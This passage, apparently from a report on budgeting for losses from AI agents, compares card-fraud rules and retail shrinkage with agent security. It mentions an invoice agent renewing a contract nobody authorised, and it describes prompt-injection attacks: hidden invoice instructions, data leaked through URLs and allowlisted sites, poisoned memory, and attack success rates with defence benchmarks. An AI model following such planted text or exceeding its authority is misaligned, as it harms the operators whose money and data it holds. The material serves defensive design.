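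The 6.43 cents covers only fraud losses, one of the three terms in the total-cost formula. It leaves out what the industry spends on prevention and what it loses by turning away honest customers. If shops refused twice as many doubtful orders, the published fraud rate would fall even if the shops were worse off financially.

### A fraud limit written into law

European rules normally require strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer has to prove who they are in at least two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. This stops a lot of fraud, but it also adds a step at which a buyer can give up. The EU therefore allows payment providers to skip it for payments that look safe, on condition that their fraud rates stay low. Article 18 of the regulation, *Transaction risk analysis*, and Article 19, *Calculation of fraud rates*, set out how this works:

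1. The provider adds up the value of all fraudulent remote payments of one type, such as card payments, over the past 90 days. It divides this by the value of all its remote payments of that type. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money.
2. The provider compares the result with a table of reference rates. The lower its fraud rate, the larger the payments for which it can skip strong authentication.
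3. For each payment within that limit, the provider looks for warning signs in real time. It can't use the exemption if it finds unusual spending, odd information about the device, malware, a known type of fraud, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee.
4. The provider combines factors such as the payer's past spending into a risk score, which it uses to decide whether to let the payment through without the extra check.

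The reference rates come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017).

| Largest payment that can skip strong authentication | Highest fraud rate allowed, card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a provider handled €200 million of remote card payments in the past 90 days, and €100,000 of that was fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can skip strong authentication on card payments of up to €250. If fraud rose to €130,000, the rate would be 0.065%, which is too high for the €250 tier but well within the limit for the €100 tier.

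The rule for card payments is especially strict about the largest ones. A provider that wants to exempt payments five times as large needs a fraud rate 13 times lower. At the highest fraud rate allowed, the expected fraud on the largest exempt payment is 13 cents in the €100 tier, 15 cents in the €250 tier and 5 cents in the €500 tier.

A provider that exceeds its reference rate must send the authorities a plan for bringing fraud back down. Under the chapter on *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, if the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the provider must immediately stop using the exemption for that type of payment in that tier. Auditors check the calculation, and regulators can demand the figures and the method. The provider knows in advance what level of fraud will make it lose the exemption, and it can't redefine the rate after a bad quarter.

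Two companies usually handle a card payment, the bank that issued the card and the shop's payment provider. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains in *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption* that only the company using the exemption from strong authentication needs a low enough fraud rate. But the bank always has the final say and can insist on strong authentication even when the shop's provider has an excellent record, so it doesn't have to rely on the provider's fraud rate, which it may not be able to see.

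The rule can miss a high fraud rate among exempt payments because it measures fraud across all of a provider's remote payments of a given type, including those that went through strong authentication. If the hypothetical provider exempted only €20 million of its €200 million, and all €100,000 of fraud occurred in that part, the fraud rate among exempt payments would be 0.5%, but the provider would still pass with its overall rate of 0.05%. An operator that copied this method could miss a high compromise rate among the tasks that an agent does alone, because thousands of safe tasks under human review would lower the overall rate. The operator should measure the unsupervised tasks separately.

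The rule is also slow to take effect, because a provider can have too much fraud for half a year before it loses the exemption. Until then, only the cap on payment size and the real-time checks limit the damage. That may be tolerable for card fraud, which consists of many small thefts, but a similar rule for agents would need to react much sooner.

The thresholds date from 2017, and in 2023 the Commission proposed replacing the payments law behind them. Anyone applying them now should check the current text, but the method of tying permission to a measured loss rate doesn't depend on these numbers.

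### What shops know about their losses

Retailers call stock lost to theft, fraud and error "shrinkage", and usually express it as a share of sales. If a shop's records show $500,000 of goods but a count finds only $484,000, and the shop has sold $1 million of goods since the last count, its shrinkage is $16,000, or 1.6% of sales. The count can't show whether, for example, a thief took the missing goods or a clerk recorded a delivery that never arrived.

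US retailers reported losing an average of 1.6% of sales to shrinkage (missing stock) in 2022, or $112 billion in total, according to a survey by their trade body, the National Retail Federation (NRF). That is about 25 times the rate of card fraud. The survey attributed about 36% of shrinkage to theft by outsiders, 29% to theft by employees and 27% to mistakes, the public broadcaster KQED reports. Theft by outsiders alone, at about 58 cents per $100 of sales, was nine times the rate of card fraud.

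Average shrinkage had stayed at around 1.4% to 1.6% of sales for a decade, and part of the record dollar total reflected record sales. Retailers nevertheless talked about a theft crisis. Walgreens closed five San Francisco stores in 2021 and blamed organised crime, but a newspaper later found that one of them had reported only seven shoplifting incidents that year. In January 2023 the company's finance chief admitted, "Maybe we cried too much last year". Analysts at the investment bank William Blair thought shrinkage might reach 2% in 2023, but they also thought companies were probably using theft to draw attention away from other problems.

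Later figures are scarce, partly because the trade now uses other measures. SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study* describes the federation's 2026 survey, in which retailers reported 12.4% fewer shoplifting incidents in 2025 than in 2024. A percentage change is little use for setting a tolerance unless the shop also knows how much it was losing before. Police records can't supply that earlier figure, because 63% of the retailers said they reported fewer than half of store thefts.

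In *Why retailers are moving beyond shrink to measure total retail loss* (2026), the NRF argues that shrinkage is a limited measure. Companies calculate it differently, it can leave out losses outside stores, and companies see a problem in it only after the money has gone. The NRF wants retailers to combine data on theft, fraud, stock errors and supply problems. A broader measure would help a company find the cause of its losses, but would make comparisons with the 1.6% from 2022 even harder.

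### Self-checkout as a reduction in supervision

A shop that installs self-checkout saves wages because employees no longer handle every sale, but it accepts that more goods will leave unpaid for. An operator makes a similar trade-off when it lets an agent act without a person approving each step.

Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, examined this trade-off in the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, which the industry group ECR Retail Loss commissioned. The study covers 39 retailers with a combined annual turnover of €1 trillion. In stores with self-checkout, 54% of transactions now go through the machines. The University of Leicester reports that losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after installation. Stores with self-checkout also lost 33% more than comparable stores without it, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists,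 report says* (2026).

The 22% is the better evidence that the machines cause losses, because the 33% may partly reflect other differences between the stores. A busy city shop, for example, could be more likely to have both self-checkout and shoplifters. But the 22% appears to come from a smaller group. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells cameras for checkouts, says the figure comes from 8 grocery retailers and 1,300 test stores, and gives the increase as 0.26 percentage points. If that is a share of sales, a store selling €20 million of goods a year would lose an extra €52,000. Self-checkout would pay only if it saved more in wages than the store spent on these losses, the machines and the staff who watch them.

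Hopkins also estimated how often different things go wrong and how much each costs.

| What goes wrong | Share of self-checkout transactions | Average loss | Loss per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer fails to scan an item | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 | €25 to €120 |
| The customer selects the wrong product on screen | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 | About €3 |
| The customer leaves without paying for anything (a walkaway) | Much rarer than missed scans | €88 | €88 for each walkaway |

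A single walkaway costs a shop as much as 35 missed scans. If one customer in a thousand walked away, the shop could lose as much from walkaways as from all its missed scans. A shop that tracked only the number of errors would spend its money on preventing missed scans and might overlook the half of its losses that came from walkaways.

Nobody knows how much self-checkout loss is theft. Retailers' estimates range from 6% to 80% of the losses. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that most of the loss comes from ordinary people making mistakes, while the magazine described the 22% increase as theft. The estimates vary too widely to give either description much support. Some controls work without anyone judging the customer's intentions. When a screen asks shoppers to check or rescan an item, they correct the problem more than 80% of the time. The message helps honest shoppers fix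 mistakes and warns dishonest ones that the machine has detected a problem.

Physical controls can help too. One retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after it installed exit gates, and The Grocer reports that store losses fell by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months. That drop is larger than the average increase in losses from installing self-checkout, but it comes from one retailer, which may have installed the gates where losses were unusually high. Screens that show customers a video of themselves reduced losses by 12%, and technology that detects missed scans reduced them by 9%.

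Shops also still need people to watch the machines. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *ECR Retail Loss report offers insights into realities of managing self-checkout* (2022) reported that these employees needed more help noticing when something had gone wrong. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) adds that Walmart, Costco and Kroger have increased staff involvement in their self-checkout lanes. A shop should therefore not expect to save the full cost of its cashiers.

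Shops can also use random checks instead of watching every sale, but checking only part of a basket can badly understate how often errors occur. In ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), staff found errors in 2.88% of baskets when they rescanned some of the items and in 43.4% when they rescanned everything. Some of this gap arises because a partial check can miss the error. If a basket of 40 items contains one unscanned item, an employee who picks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Staff may also have chosen more suspicious baskets for the full checks. Even so, a manager who relied on partial checks would have thought that about 97% of baskets were correct. An operator could make the same mistake if its reviewers read only part of each agent task they sample.

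Full checks are more accurate, but they take longer and annoy honest people. In a survey that the consumer group Which? ran for *How AI and tech are changing in-store supermarket shopping*, customers who scan as they shop complained repeatedly about having their goods rescanned. A shop can limit the delay and annoyance by doing fewer checks but making each one complete, which also gives it a much better estimate of its losses.

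Some shops limit how much a customer can buy without a cashier. Target restricted its self-checkout lanes to 10 items in 2024. TechSpot attributes this to convenience, since the lanes work best for small purchases, but the limit also reduces what the shop can lose in one sale. An item limit is crude, because ten bottles of whisky are worth much more than ten packets of gum. The EU's payment tiers are more precise because they limit value. Self-checkout purchases are already smaller on average. RetailDetail reports that self-checkout handles 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales, so the average purchase there is worth about 60% as much as one at a staffed till.

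Other retailers have decided that self-checkout is not worth the losses. Dollar General removed it from 12,000 stores in 2024. In a 2026 survey of 340 retail operators, 36% planned to invest in the technology, down seven percentage points from a year earlier. Removing self-checkout is expensive once a shop has bought the machines and let its cashiers go, so it makes sense to test it in a few stores first.

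Evidence is mixed on whether retailers are getting better at managing these losses. Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018, while The Grocer reports that losses from self-checkout have grown as a share of total store sales. Both can be true if customers have moved to self-checkout and other kinds of loss have fallen. Some retailers expect more customers to adapt by switching barcodes, hiding one product behind another or making their payments fail on purpose, and most systems for detecting missed scans can't catch a failed payment. In the NRF's 2026 survey, shoplifting fell, but 69% of retailers reported an increase in phone scams and 42% an increase in gift card fraud, so a shop that measured only shoplifting would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in fraud.

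### When tolerating losses works

Card companies can manage fraud to within hundredths of a percentage point because they find out about much of it. Each payment leaves a record, and cardholders have a good reason to report payments they didn't make. Shops get no such report when a customer forgets to scan an item. Kiosk Marketplace reports that Hopkins's study recommended measuring self-checkout losses more rigorously and better analyzing whether the investment pays off. Operators of agents could easily end up in the same position as shops, since a compromised agent can leave normal-looking logs.

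Both industries also have many small losses, which makes the yearly total predictable. If a business expects *n* independent losses of similar size, the yearly total typically varies by about 1/√*n* of its average. With 10,000 expected losses, that is 1%, so the business can plan for them much like rent. For the hypothetical firm that expects two compromises a year, it is about 71%. That firm can still set money aside, but it can't treat one quiet year as evidence that its estimate was right. Payment and item limits help keep each loss small, but they can't make losses independent.

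The business that decides how much to spend on prevention also pays for the losses. A shop that absorbs card fraud has a reason to improve its checks, and a retailer pays for shrinkage out of its profits, although it may pass some of the cost on through higher prices. But McKenzie warns that in cases such as identity theft, companies can "spend other people's risk budgets", and sees a role for regulation there. Under the total-cost formula, a company that bears only a quarter of each loss will stop spending on prevention when the next dollar would prevent $4 of harm, because the company itself would save only $1. An operator whose agent exposes customers' records has the same incentive to spend too little, unless a contract or the law makes it pay for the harm.

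## What does it mean to assume a breach, and how is its damage bounded?

Card companies can plan around a fraud rate partly because each card's limit caps how much a thief can take from it. An agent with access to a firm's bank account or customer records has no such limit, and a single compromise could cost more than years of petty fraud. For systems like this, security engineers use a practice called assume breach, in which they design the system as if an attacker were already inside, so that the attacker finds little to take or damage. For an agent, this means supposing that an attacker has chosen its next action and asking how much harm that action could do.

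### From guarded networks to zero trust

Companies long protected their networks mainly by keeping intruders out, but by the late 2000s some were also planning for intruders who got in. *Always Assume* (Rich, 2009) describes how the security firm Securosis planned around the statement "Our website will be hacked". The firm couldn't afford to check all the code in the outside software that ran its site, so it kept the site apart from its other systems, stored no sensitive information about visitors there, made staff use passwords they used nowhere else, and kept several levels of backups.

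US officials were saying similar things in public by 2010. That December, Debora Plunkett, who ran the National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate, told a forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", eWeek reported. The analyst John Pescatore told the magazine that this was an old position at the agency. Carr (2012), in *Assumption of Breach*, wrote that people in government already used that name for the idea, and listed stopping critical data from leaving the network as one of its two main tactics. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) described the company's own "Assume Breach" strategy, in which staff attack its cloud services to test how well their colleagues detect and respond to break-ins. Microsoft had worked this way for years before it told customers.

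*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out design principles that assume a breach. It traces the idea to a Defense Department strategy and to the Jericho Forum's work in 2004, before John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester coined the name "zero trust". An intruder who gets past the outer defences of an older network can move freely between machines. A zero-trust network limits this by checking who is making each request, even when it comes from inside the network, and by giving each user or program access only to what it needs.

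A system that agents use has to check whether each action belongs to the agent's task, as well as whether the agent may use the system. A compromised agent passes an identity test because it is still the firm's agent and its credential (the password, key or token that gives it access) is genuine. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can continue its work. The seller and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract.

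### How often, or how bad?

An engineer who assumes a breach sets the probability of compromise to one and works out how large the loss could be. This differs from fraud tolerance, where a card company estimates how often fraud occurs and multiplies that rate by the average loss.

The two questions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the firm with the purchasing agent has $250,000 in the bank and could lose $50,000 at once without missing its payroll. If it gives the agent full control of the account and expects one compromise every 100 years, its expected loss is at most $2,500 a year. That looks affordable, but a single compromise could close the firm. If the agent could reach only $5,000 and was compromised every year, the expected loss could be as high as $5,000 a year, but the firm would survive each incident.

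The operator should therefore design around the worst possible loss wherever a single compromise could ruin the operator, cause irreversible damage, or harm people who never agreed to the risk. Once the agent is unable to cause such losses, the operator can manage the remaining ones by keeping them to an acceptable rate, as a shop does with theft.

The operator should also design around severity when it can't measure the rate of compromise well enough. Suppose the firm meets 100 attacks a year and wants no more than a 0.1% yearly chance of losing the whole account. To meet that target, at most one attack in 100,000 can succeed. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 300,000 different test scenarios with no successful attacks to show this, so removing the agent's access to the account is much easier.

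But Rich warns that basing every decision on worst cases costs too much. Securosis assumed that someone would hack its website, but also that nobody would waste a valuable unknown software flaw on a small group of analysts, so it didn't buy extra protection against such an attack. An operator can likewise let an agent read public web pages with few restrictions and save the strictest limits for payments and private records.

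To estimate severity, OpenAI suggests starting with the "reachable surface", which is all the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with the controls in place. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing the agent can finish before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For example, an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies may have a large reachable surface. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send a harmful message alone, but it may still have another way to leak what it has read.

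### Ways to limit the blast radius

An operator can start limiting the damage by restricting the agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that each credential cover only the resources and operations a task needs and expire when the task ends. They also recommend that systems check permission at every use. In one of their scenarios, a support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old approvals to reach customer accounts, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

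Short-lived credentials protect mainly against the use of stolen credentials. They do less against an agent that an attacker is already steering, because an agent that acts once a second can take 900 actions before a 15-minute credential expires. Narrow permissions limit what all of those actions can do. OpenAI says that stopping an agent may leave a credential valid elsewhere, while cancelling the credential may not stop work already under way. An operator that discovers a compromise therefore has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials.

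Another method is to assign reading and acting to separate agents. The six agencies suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict rules for what passes between them. The separation depends on those rules, because a planted instruction can survive in a free-text summary and manipulate the acting agent. If the reader can send only an invoice number and an amount, an attacker can still falsify those values but can't add an instruction to email the firm's contracts.

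Restricting an agent's outbound connections makes it harder to send stolen data out. Blocking email isn't enough, because an agent can also leak an account number by putting it in the address of a web page or image that it loads from the attacker's server. A list of permitted sites helps only if attackers can't receive data through any of them. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a guide for engineers by manveerc, describes a case in which the list for Google's Antigravity coding tool included a public site that collects whatever anyone sends it. A web guide containing malicious instructions could make the agent send cloud access keys there.

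Isolated workspaces keep one compromised task from affecting others. Each task gets its own files, credentials and network rules, and the agent can't alter the logs that investigators will need. OpenAI points out that the software that runs an agent doesn't necessarily provide this isolation, so the operator has to check. Saved notes are a common weak point, because an agent can store a planted instruction during one task and read it in a fresh workspace later.

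The operator can also set software to withdraw an agent's permissions automatically. The six agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly, but these work only if the monitoring software notices the behaviour in time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies a rule that needs no detection. As soon as the agent reads untrusted content, the software removes every tool that an attacker could use through a planted instruction, and it never gives those tools back during the run.

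Dongol proved that this rule prevents planted instructions from causing leaks in agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. An attacker who plants an instruction learns no more than the same agent would have revealed if its model ignored such instructions. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single action, and it doesn't cover sabotage that leaks nothing.

Removing an agent's ability to send messages prevents a leak only if it happens early enough. If the agent reads a malicious email, then a private account number, and only then loses the ability, it can leak the number before that happens. Removing the ability after the email but before the account number is still too late if the agent remembers other secrets from earlier work.

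Dongol's rule also stops the agent from using those tools for legitimate work after reading. An agent that has to answer an email, for example, couldn't reply once it had read the email. Human approval can restore some of this usefulness, but the approval has to cover the exact message and recipient. In Dongol's example, a user approves the agent's next message, and a planted instruction makes the agent use up that approval by sending private data before the real reply.

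### An invoice agent with two kinds of credential

Suppose the agent receives a $1,200 invoice from one of the firm's 400 suppliers. The invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a different bank account and forward the firm's contracts, and the agent follows them. The damage depends on what the agent's credential allows it to do.

In one design, the agent uses an administrator password that it shares with other systems. In the other, it gets a token for this invoice alone, roughly as OpenAI describes:

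1. Ordinary software matches the invoice to a purchase order in the firm's records and creates a task token that states the supplier and the largest payment allowed.
2. When the agent asks to pay, a separate service exchanges the task token for a credential that works only for that payment.
3. The payment system compares the amount with the purchase order and the bank account with the supplier's record. It refuses the payment if either is wrong.
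4. The credential expires after one payment or 15 minutes, the lifetime that manveerc suggests as a starting point.

| What the attacker tries | Shared administrator password | Token for one invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Take money | Pay any account, up to the full $250,000 | Make one payment of up to $1,200 to the supplier's existing account |
| Redirect later payments | Change the bank details of all 400 suppliers | No access |
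| Read private documents | Open every contract, invoice and mailbox | Open one invoice, one purchase order and one supplier record |
| Send documents out | Email anyone | Send a receipt to the supplier's address on file |
| Hide the evidence | Edit or delete the logs | No access |
| Come back later | Use the password until someone changes it | Use the token for at most 15 minutes |

The agent is equally easy to fool in both designs. If the firm suffers two compromises a year, the token limits the misdirected money to $2,400 a year, all of it paid to real suppliers, whom the firm can ask to return it. With the administrator password, the first compromise could empty the account. The token also makes an incident easier to investigate and stop, because the firm can cancel the token without interrupting the other systems that use the administrator password.

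The protection a token provides depends on the service that issues it. If the agent could choose the purchase order or edit the supplier's record, an attacker could make the agent request a token that permits more. The issuing service also has broad powers, so it has to run where the agent can't change it. Each token limits only one task, so the firm also needs a limit on total spending.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

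Some permissions are much more dangerous together than alone. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, and calls that figure "very much a failing grade" in web security. A shop would probably be delighted to prevent 95% of its fraud because it can absorb the remaining losses, but nobody can take back a stolen medical file.

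The trifecta covers data theft, but an attacker may prefer to delete files or move money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

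An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check on its actions. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the operator can let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new.

The firm's purchasing agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' websites, has access to the firm's money and places orders. Under the Rule of Two, the firm would have to have someone approve the agent's orders or limit it to price lists that staff had checked. manveerc says almost every use people want involves all three properties, and Meta concedes that some popular uses, such as background work where approval would be disruptive, don't fit the rule well.

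The rule is easy to apply because each property is either present or absent, but this also makes it crude. An agent with a $200 prepaid card and one with a $250,000 bank account may both count as having access to a sensitive system. Following the rule also does not guarantee safety. Meta notes that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it, and that an agent with only two properties can still make mistakes or give misleading answers.

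An agent can change its combination of capabilities partway through a session. Meta describes an agent that browses the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol's result about timing supports this, as long as the agent has no private data while it is browsing.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL separates commands from data so that an agent can use outside content without letting that content choose its actions. One model writes a program from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A second model, which can't take actions, extracts facts such as dates and names from outside content. Text hidden in that content can corrupt these facts but can't add steps to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and blocks actions that depend on untrusted data in ways its policy forbids.

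This fails when the user wants the content to determine the steps. If a manager forwards a caterer's email and tells the agent to do what the caterer asks, no model can write the full program before reading the email.

*Trident* (2026) describes a design for such jobs. Its planning model never reads the email. It sends questions to a second model, which reads the email but has no permissions and can return only answers from a fixed list. The planner might ask whether the email contains an invoice and which of three approved suppliers sent it. The attacker can influence those answers, but only six combinations are possible, and none contains a new bank account number. A third model uses only the user's request to write rules for the task, such as a limit of one payment of at most $5,000 to an approved supplier's account. Software then checks every action against those rules and asks the user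 about some of the actions the rules don't cover.

The Trident researchers compared these designs on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks, and on ReplanInject, their own set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to outside content. They deliberately used older models, because the newest ones resist most of the attacks in such tests. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with the user approving every request:

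| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent. On ReplanInject, it often blocked harmless actions because they depended on something in the email. Trident completed far more of those tasks, but it asked for approval about once per attacked run and cost roughly eight times as much as the undefended agent. If users had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack would have succeeded against Trident. Real users will miss some, so the true rate of successful attacks is probably between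 zero and 4.1%.

Trident also comes with a proof that an attacker can cause only a limited number of different courses of action. The limit doubles with every bit of information that the planner receives from untrusted content or its effects. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers alone, which allows more than 500,000 courses of action, so the limit offers little protection by itself. An attacker needs only one harmful course that the rules permit. In these tests, the protection came from hiding the text, restricting the permitted actions and asking the user.

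Whether such a design is worth using depends on how much damage a compromise could do. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 tasks a year, 100 of them encounter an attack, and the AgentDojo rates for GPT-4.1 apply. CaMeL would prevent about 34 compromises and leave about 40,000 more tasks unfinished. If each compromise cost $500, CaMeL would save about $17,000, so it would be worth using only if each unfinished task cost less than about 42 cents. At $1 million per compromise, it would save about $34 million and be worth using even if each unfinished task cost hundreds of dollars.

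CaMeL is harder to justify when the model already resists most attacks and a successful attack would do little harm. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a defence, and adding CaMeL cut the tasks it completed from 86.6% to 46.4%. CaMeL did help against ReplanInject attacks, 12.9% of which succeeded without a defence and none with CaMeL. An operator could use CaMeL for the few tasks that could cause severe harm, and a defence that reduces task completion less for the rest.

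### Containment ahead of efficiency

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the same caution to whole organisations in their guidance of 1 May 2026. They want organisations to assume that their agents may behave unexpectedly, so for now they rank resilience, reversibility and containment above efficiency.

Resilience means an agent stops and asks a person when it is uncertain, and the rest of the system keeps working if one part fails. Reversibility means staff can restore an earlier, working state. Containment means a failure stays within a small part of the system. For the invoice agent, this ranking would favour a separate token for each invoice over one password that lets the agent pay the whole day's invoices faster.

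The six agencies advise organisations to expand an agent's access in stages and to withdraw some of it after failures. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that decides this itself could be manipulated into skipping approval. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

The guidance gives dozens of recommendations but no figures for how much risk is acceptable or how much efficiency to give up. A small firm that can't afford all of them could start with credentials. In the worst-case list for the invoice agent, one change to its credentials removed most of what an attacker could reach.

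The agencies recommend classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. Limits can change all three, so a $1,200 payment to a known supplier might qualify as low-risk even though full control of the bank account would not. But the agencies also restrict agents to non-sensitive work. An agent that answers patients' questions from their medical files would break this restriction even with a token that expires after 15 minutes, because it needs the sensitive data.

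## How is a loss budget calculated?

To set a loss budget, an operator estimates what it will lose to compromise in an average month, adds enough to cover an ordinary bad month, and separately rules out any loss it could not survive. The arithmetic is easy, but the operator usually has to guess at least one of the inputs.

### The expected loss of a purchasing agent

Suppose a mid-sized company lets an agent order its supplies. Every input here is an assumption, chosen to keep the sums simple.

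| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Orders per month | 20,000 |
| Average order | $80 |
| Saving per order, compared with an employee placing it | $3 |
| Exposure rate | 0.5% of orders |
| Attack success rate | 2% |
| Most that one compromise can take | $500 |

The expected loss follows from these:

1. The agent spends 20,000 × $80 = $1.6 million a month and saves the company $60,000.
2. It meets an attack in 20,000 × 0.5% = 100 orders.
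3. Of those attacks, 100 × 2% = 2 succeed.
4. The company loses at most 2 × $500 = $1,000 a month, which is 6.25 basis points of spending, or 5 cents per order.

That is close to the 6.4 basis points that card fraud costs worldwide, but the match comes from the assumed inputs and can't be used to judge whether agents are as safe as cards.

The calculation uses the $500 cap rather than the $80 average order because attackers go for the largest amounts. It leaves out the cost of dealing with each incident. If an employee paid $50 an hour spends four hours on each one, the monthly cost rises from $1,000 to $1,400.

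The 2% is close to the highest rate consistent with no compromises in 129 test scenarios. The exposure rate is a less reliable guess. If it could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, the expected loss ranges from $100 to $10,000 a month.

### From an average month to a budget

A budget of exactly $1,000 would be too small, because the number of compromises varies by chance. If compromises are independent and occur at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* compromises in a month is

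***P*(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!**

With an average of two, the months look like this:

| Compromises in the month | Loss | Share of months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | $500 | 27.1% |
| 2 | $1,000 | 27.1% |
| 3 | $1,500 | 18.0% |
| 4 | $2,000 | 9.0% |
| 5 | $2,500 | 3.6% |
| 6 or more | $3,000 or more | 1.7% |

Losses would exceed a $1,000 budget in about a third of months even if the estimates were correct. They would exceed a $2,500 budget in 1.7% of months. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 18%, so a single overrun is weak evidence of a problem. These figures are too optimistic if one planted text can compromise many orders at once.

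Suppose the attack success rate is 30%, about what red-teamers achieved against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. The agent would be compromised an average of 30 times a month, for an expected loss of $15,000, or 94 basis points. A $2,500 budget would typically be used up by the fifth day. To keep overruns about as rare as before, the company would need a budget of $21,000, which losses would exceed in about 1.5% of months. That budget is 1.4 times the average loss, whereas the $2,500 budget was 2.5 times the average, because the total of many independent losses varies less, relative to its average, than the total of a few.

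When 30% of attacks succeed, the agent still saves $60,000 and loses only $15,000. It would save more than it lost even if all 100 attacks succeeded. This is a poor reason to accept the higher rate, because the company should still buy any protection that saves more than it costs, and attackers who succeed almost a third of the time will probably come back. If they attacked 2% of orders instead of 0.5%, the losses would equal the whole saving.

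### Rare losses that an average hides

Risk managers use two other measures to describe bad months. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 95% of months. For the agent with a 2% attack success rate, it is $2,500. The 95% expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of months. For the same agent, it is about $2,725.

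The two are close here because the $500 cap keeps the loss from every compromise small. Suppose instead that the payment software has a flaw, and that each month there is a one-in-500 chance that an attacker uses it to take $500,000.

| Measure | Capped compromises only | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly loss | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 95% value at risk | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 99% value at risk | $3,000 | $3,000 |
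| 95% expected shortfall | $2,725 | About $22,700 |

The flaw leaves value at risk unchanged, because the disaster happens in fewer than one month in 100. But it makes expected shortfall more than eight times as high, so expected shortfall is the better warning of a rare, large loss. An operator can include expected shortfall when deciding how much to set aside. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose an insurance premium that adds a fraction of the expected shortfall to the expected loss. With a fraction of 0.3, one of the values they tested, and no other margin, the company would set aside about $1,800 a month without the flaw and $8,800 with it.

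Setting money aside for a loss doesn't make the loss smaller. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, more accurate pricing left the worst losses unchanged, but controls reduced them. A rule that intervened only where the avoided loss exceeded the cost of intervening cut the 95% expected shortfall across 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents by 72%. The rule sent 18.8% of runs for review, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved about the same protection. The runs were real, but the researchers assigned the dollar losses using rules based on public incidents.

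Even expected shortfall can make a ruinous loss look affordable. A company that could easily cover $22,700 might close after losing $500,000, and a loss with a one-in-500 chance each month has about a 21% chance of happening at least once in ten years. The operator therefore also needs a survival limit, the most it could lose in one episode and still keep operating, which applies however unlikely the loss seems.

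Suppose the company could survive losing at most $200,000. Even with the $500 cap on each order, an attacker who controlled all of the agent's roughly 667 daily orders could take about $333,000 before the company reviewed the day's spending. To keep the possible loss within $200,000, the company has to limit the agent's total spending or check it more often.

### How much to spend on prevention

A loss budget should cover only the losses that remain after the operator has bought sensible protection. Two researchers at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much protection that is. In their model, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds with the current defences, *L* is the potential loss (the chance of an attack times the damage if it succeeds), and *z* is the extra amount a firm spends on security. The function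 *S*(*z*, *v*) gives the chance of success after that spending. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

**net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z***

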